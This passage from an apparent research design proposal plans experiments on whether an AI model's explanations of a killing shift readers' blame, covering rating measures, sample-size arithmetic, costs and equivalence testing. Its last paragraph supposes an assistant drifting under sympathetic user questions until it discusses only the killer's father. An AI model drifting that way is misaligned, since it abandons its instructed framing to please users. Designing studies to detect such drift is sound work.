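| Causal account with victim paragraph | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reasons and choices | 6.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

If the results looked like this, the paragraph about the victim would have kept blame high by making people overlook a real excuse, and the answer with reasons and choices would be the best of the four.

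Besides blame, participants should rate how wrong the killing was, how angry they feel, how much compassion they have for Daniel, whether he could have held back and whether he owes anyone an account of what he did. They should also choose a sentence for Daniel and rate how much they think the assistant blames him. Separate ratings would show whether the assistant's answer had calmed people, led them to excuse Daniel or made the killing seem less wrong. Repeating the questions two weeks later, as Teng's team did, would show whether any change lasts. Using several crimes of different severity would help keep the ratings from bunching at the top of the scale.

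The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. For a d of 0.15, this gives about 700, which is also the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited for each of their labels. If the standard deviation is 1.2, a d of 0.15 means a difference of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale.

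Five replies and two versions of the crime make ten groups, or 7,000 people. Comparing two replies' sensitivity involves four groups instead of two, so the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would rise to about 0.21 standard deviations. Testing four replies against the unrelated one also requires a stricter significance level, which would raise the smallest detectable drift to about 0.18. At the $12 an hour that Ibrahim's team paid, ten minutes from each participant would cost $14,000 before the recruitment platform's fees.

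A drift that isn't statistically significant would not show that an answer keeps responsibility in view. The researchers should decide beforehand how much drift is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. With 700 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.10 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so an answer with no measured drift would meet a limit of 0.15.

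Fixed texts would show how each answer affects readers, but real users ask follow-up questions. In a second experiment, participants could talk freely to an assistant instructed to explain Daniel in one of these ways. The researchers would need to read the conversations as well as the ratings, because an assistant might begin with Daniel's choices and, after a few sympathetic questions from the user, end up discussing only his father.
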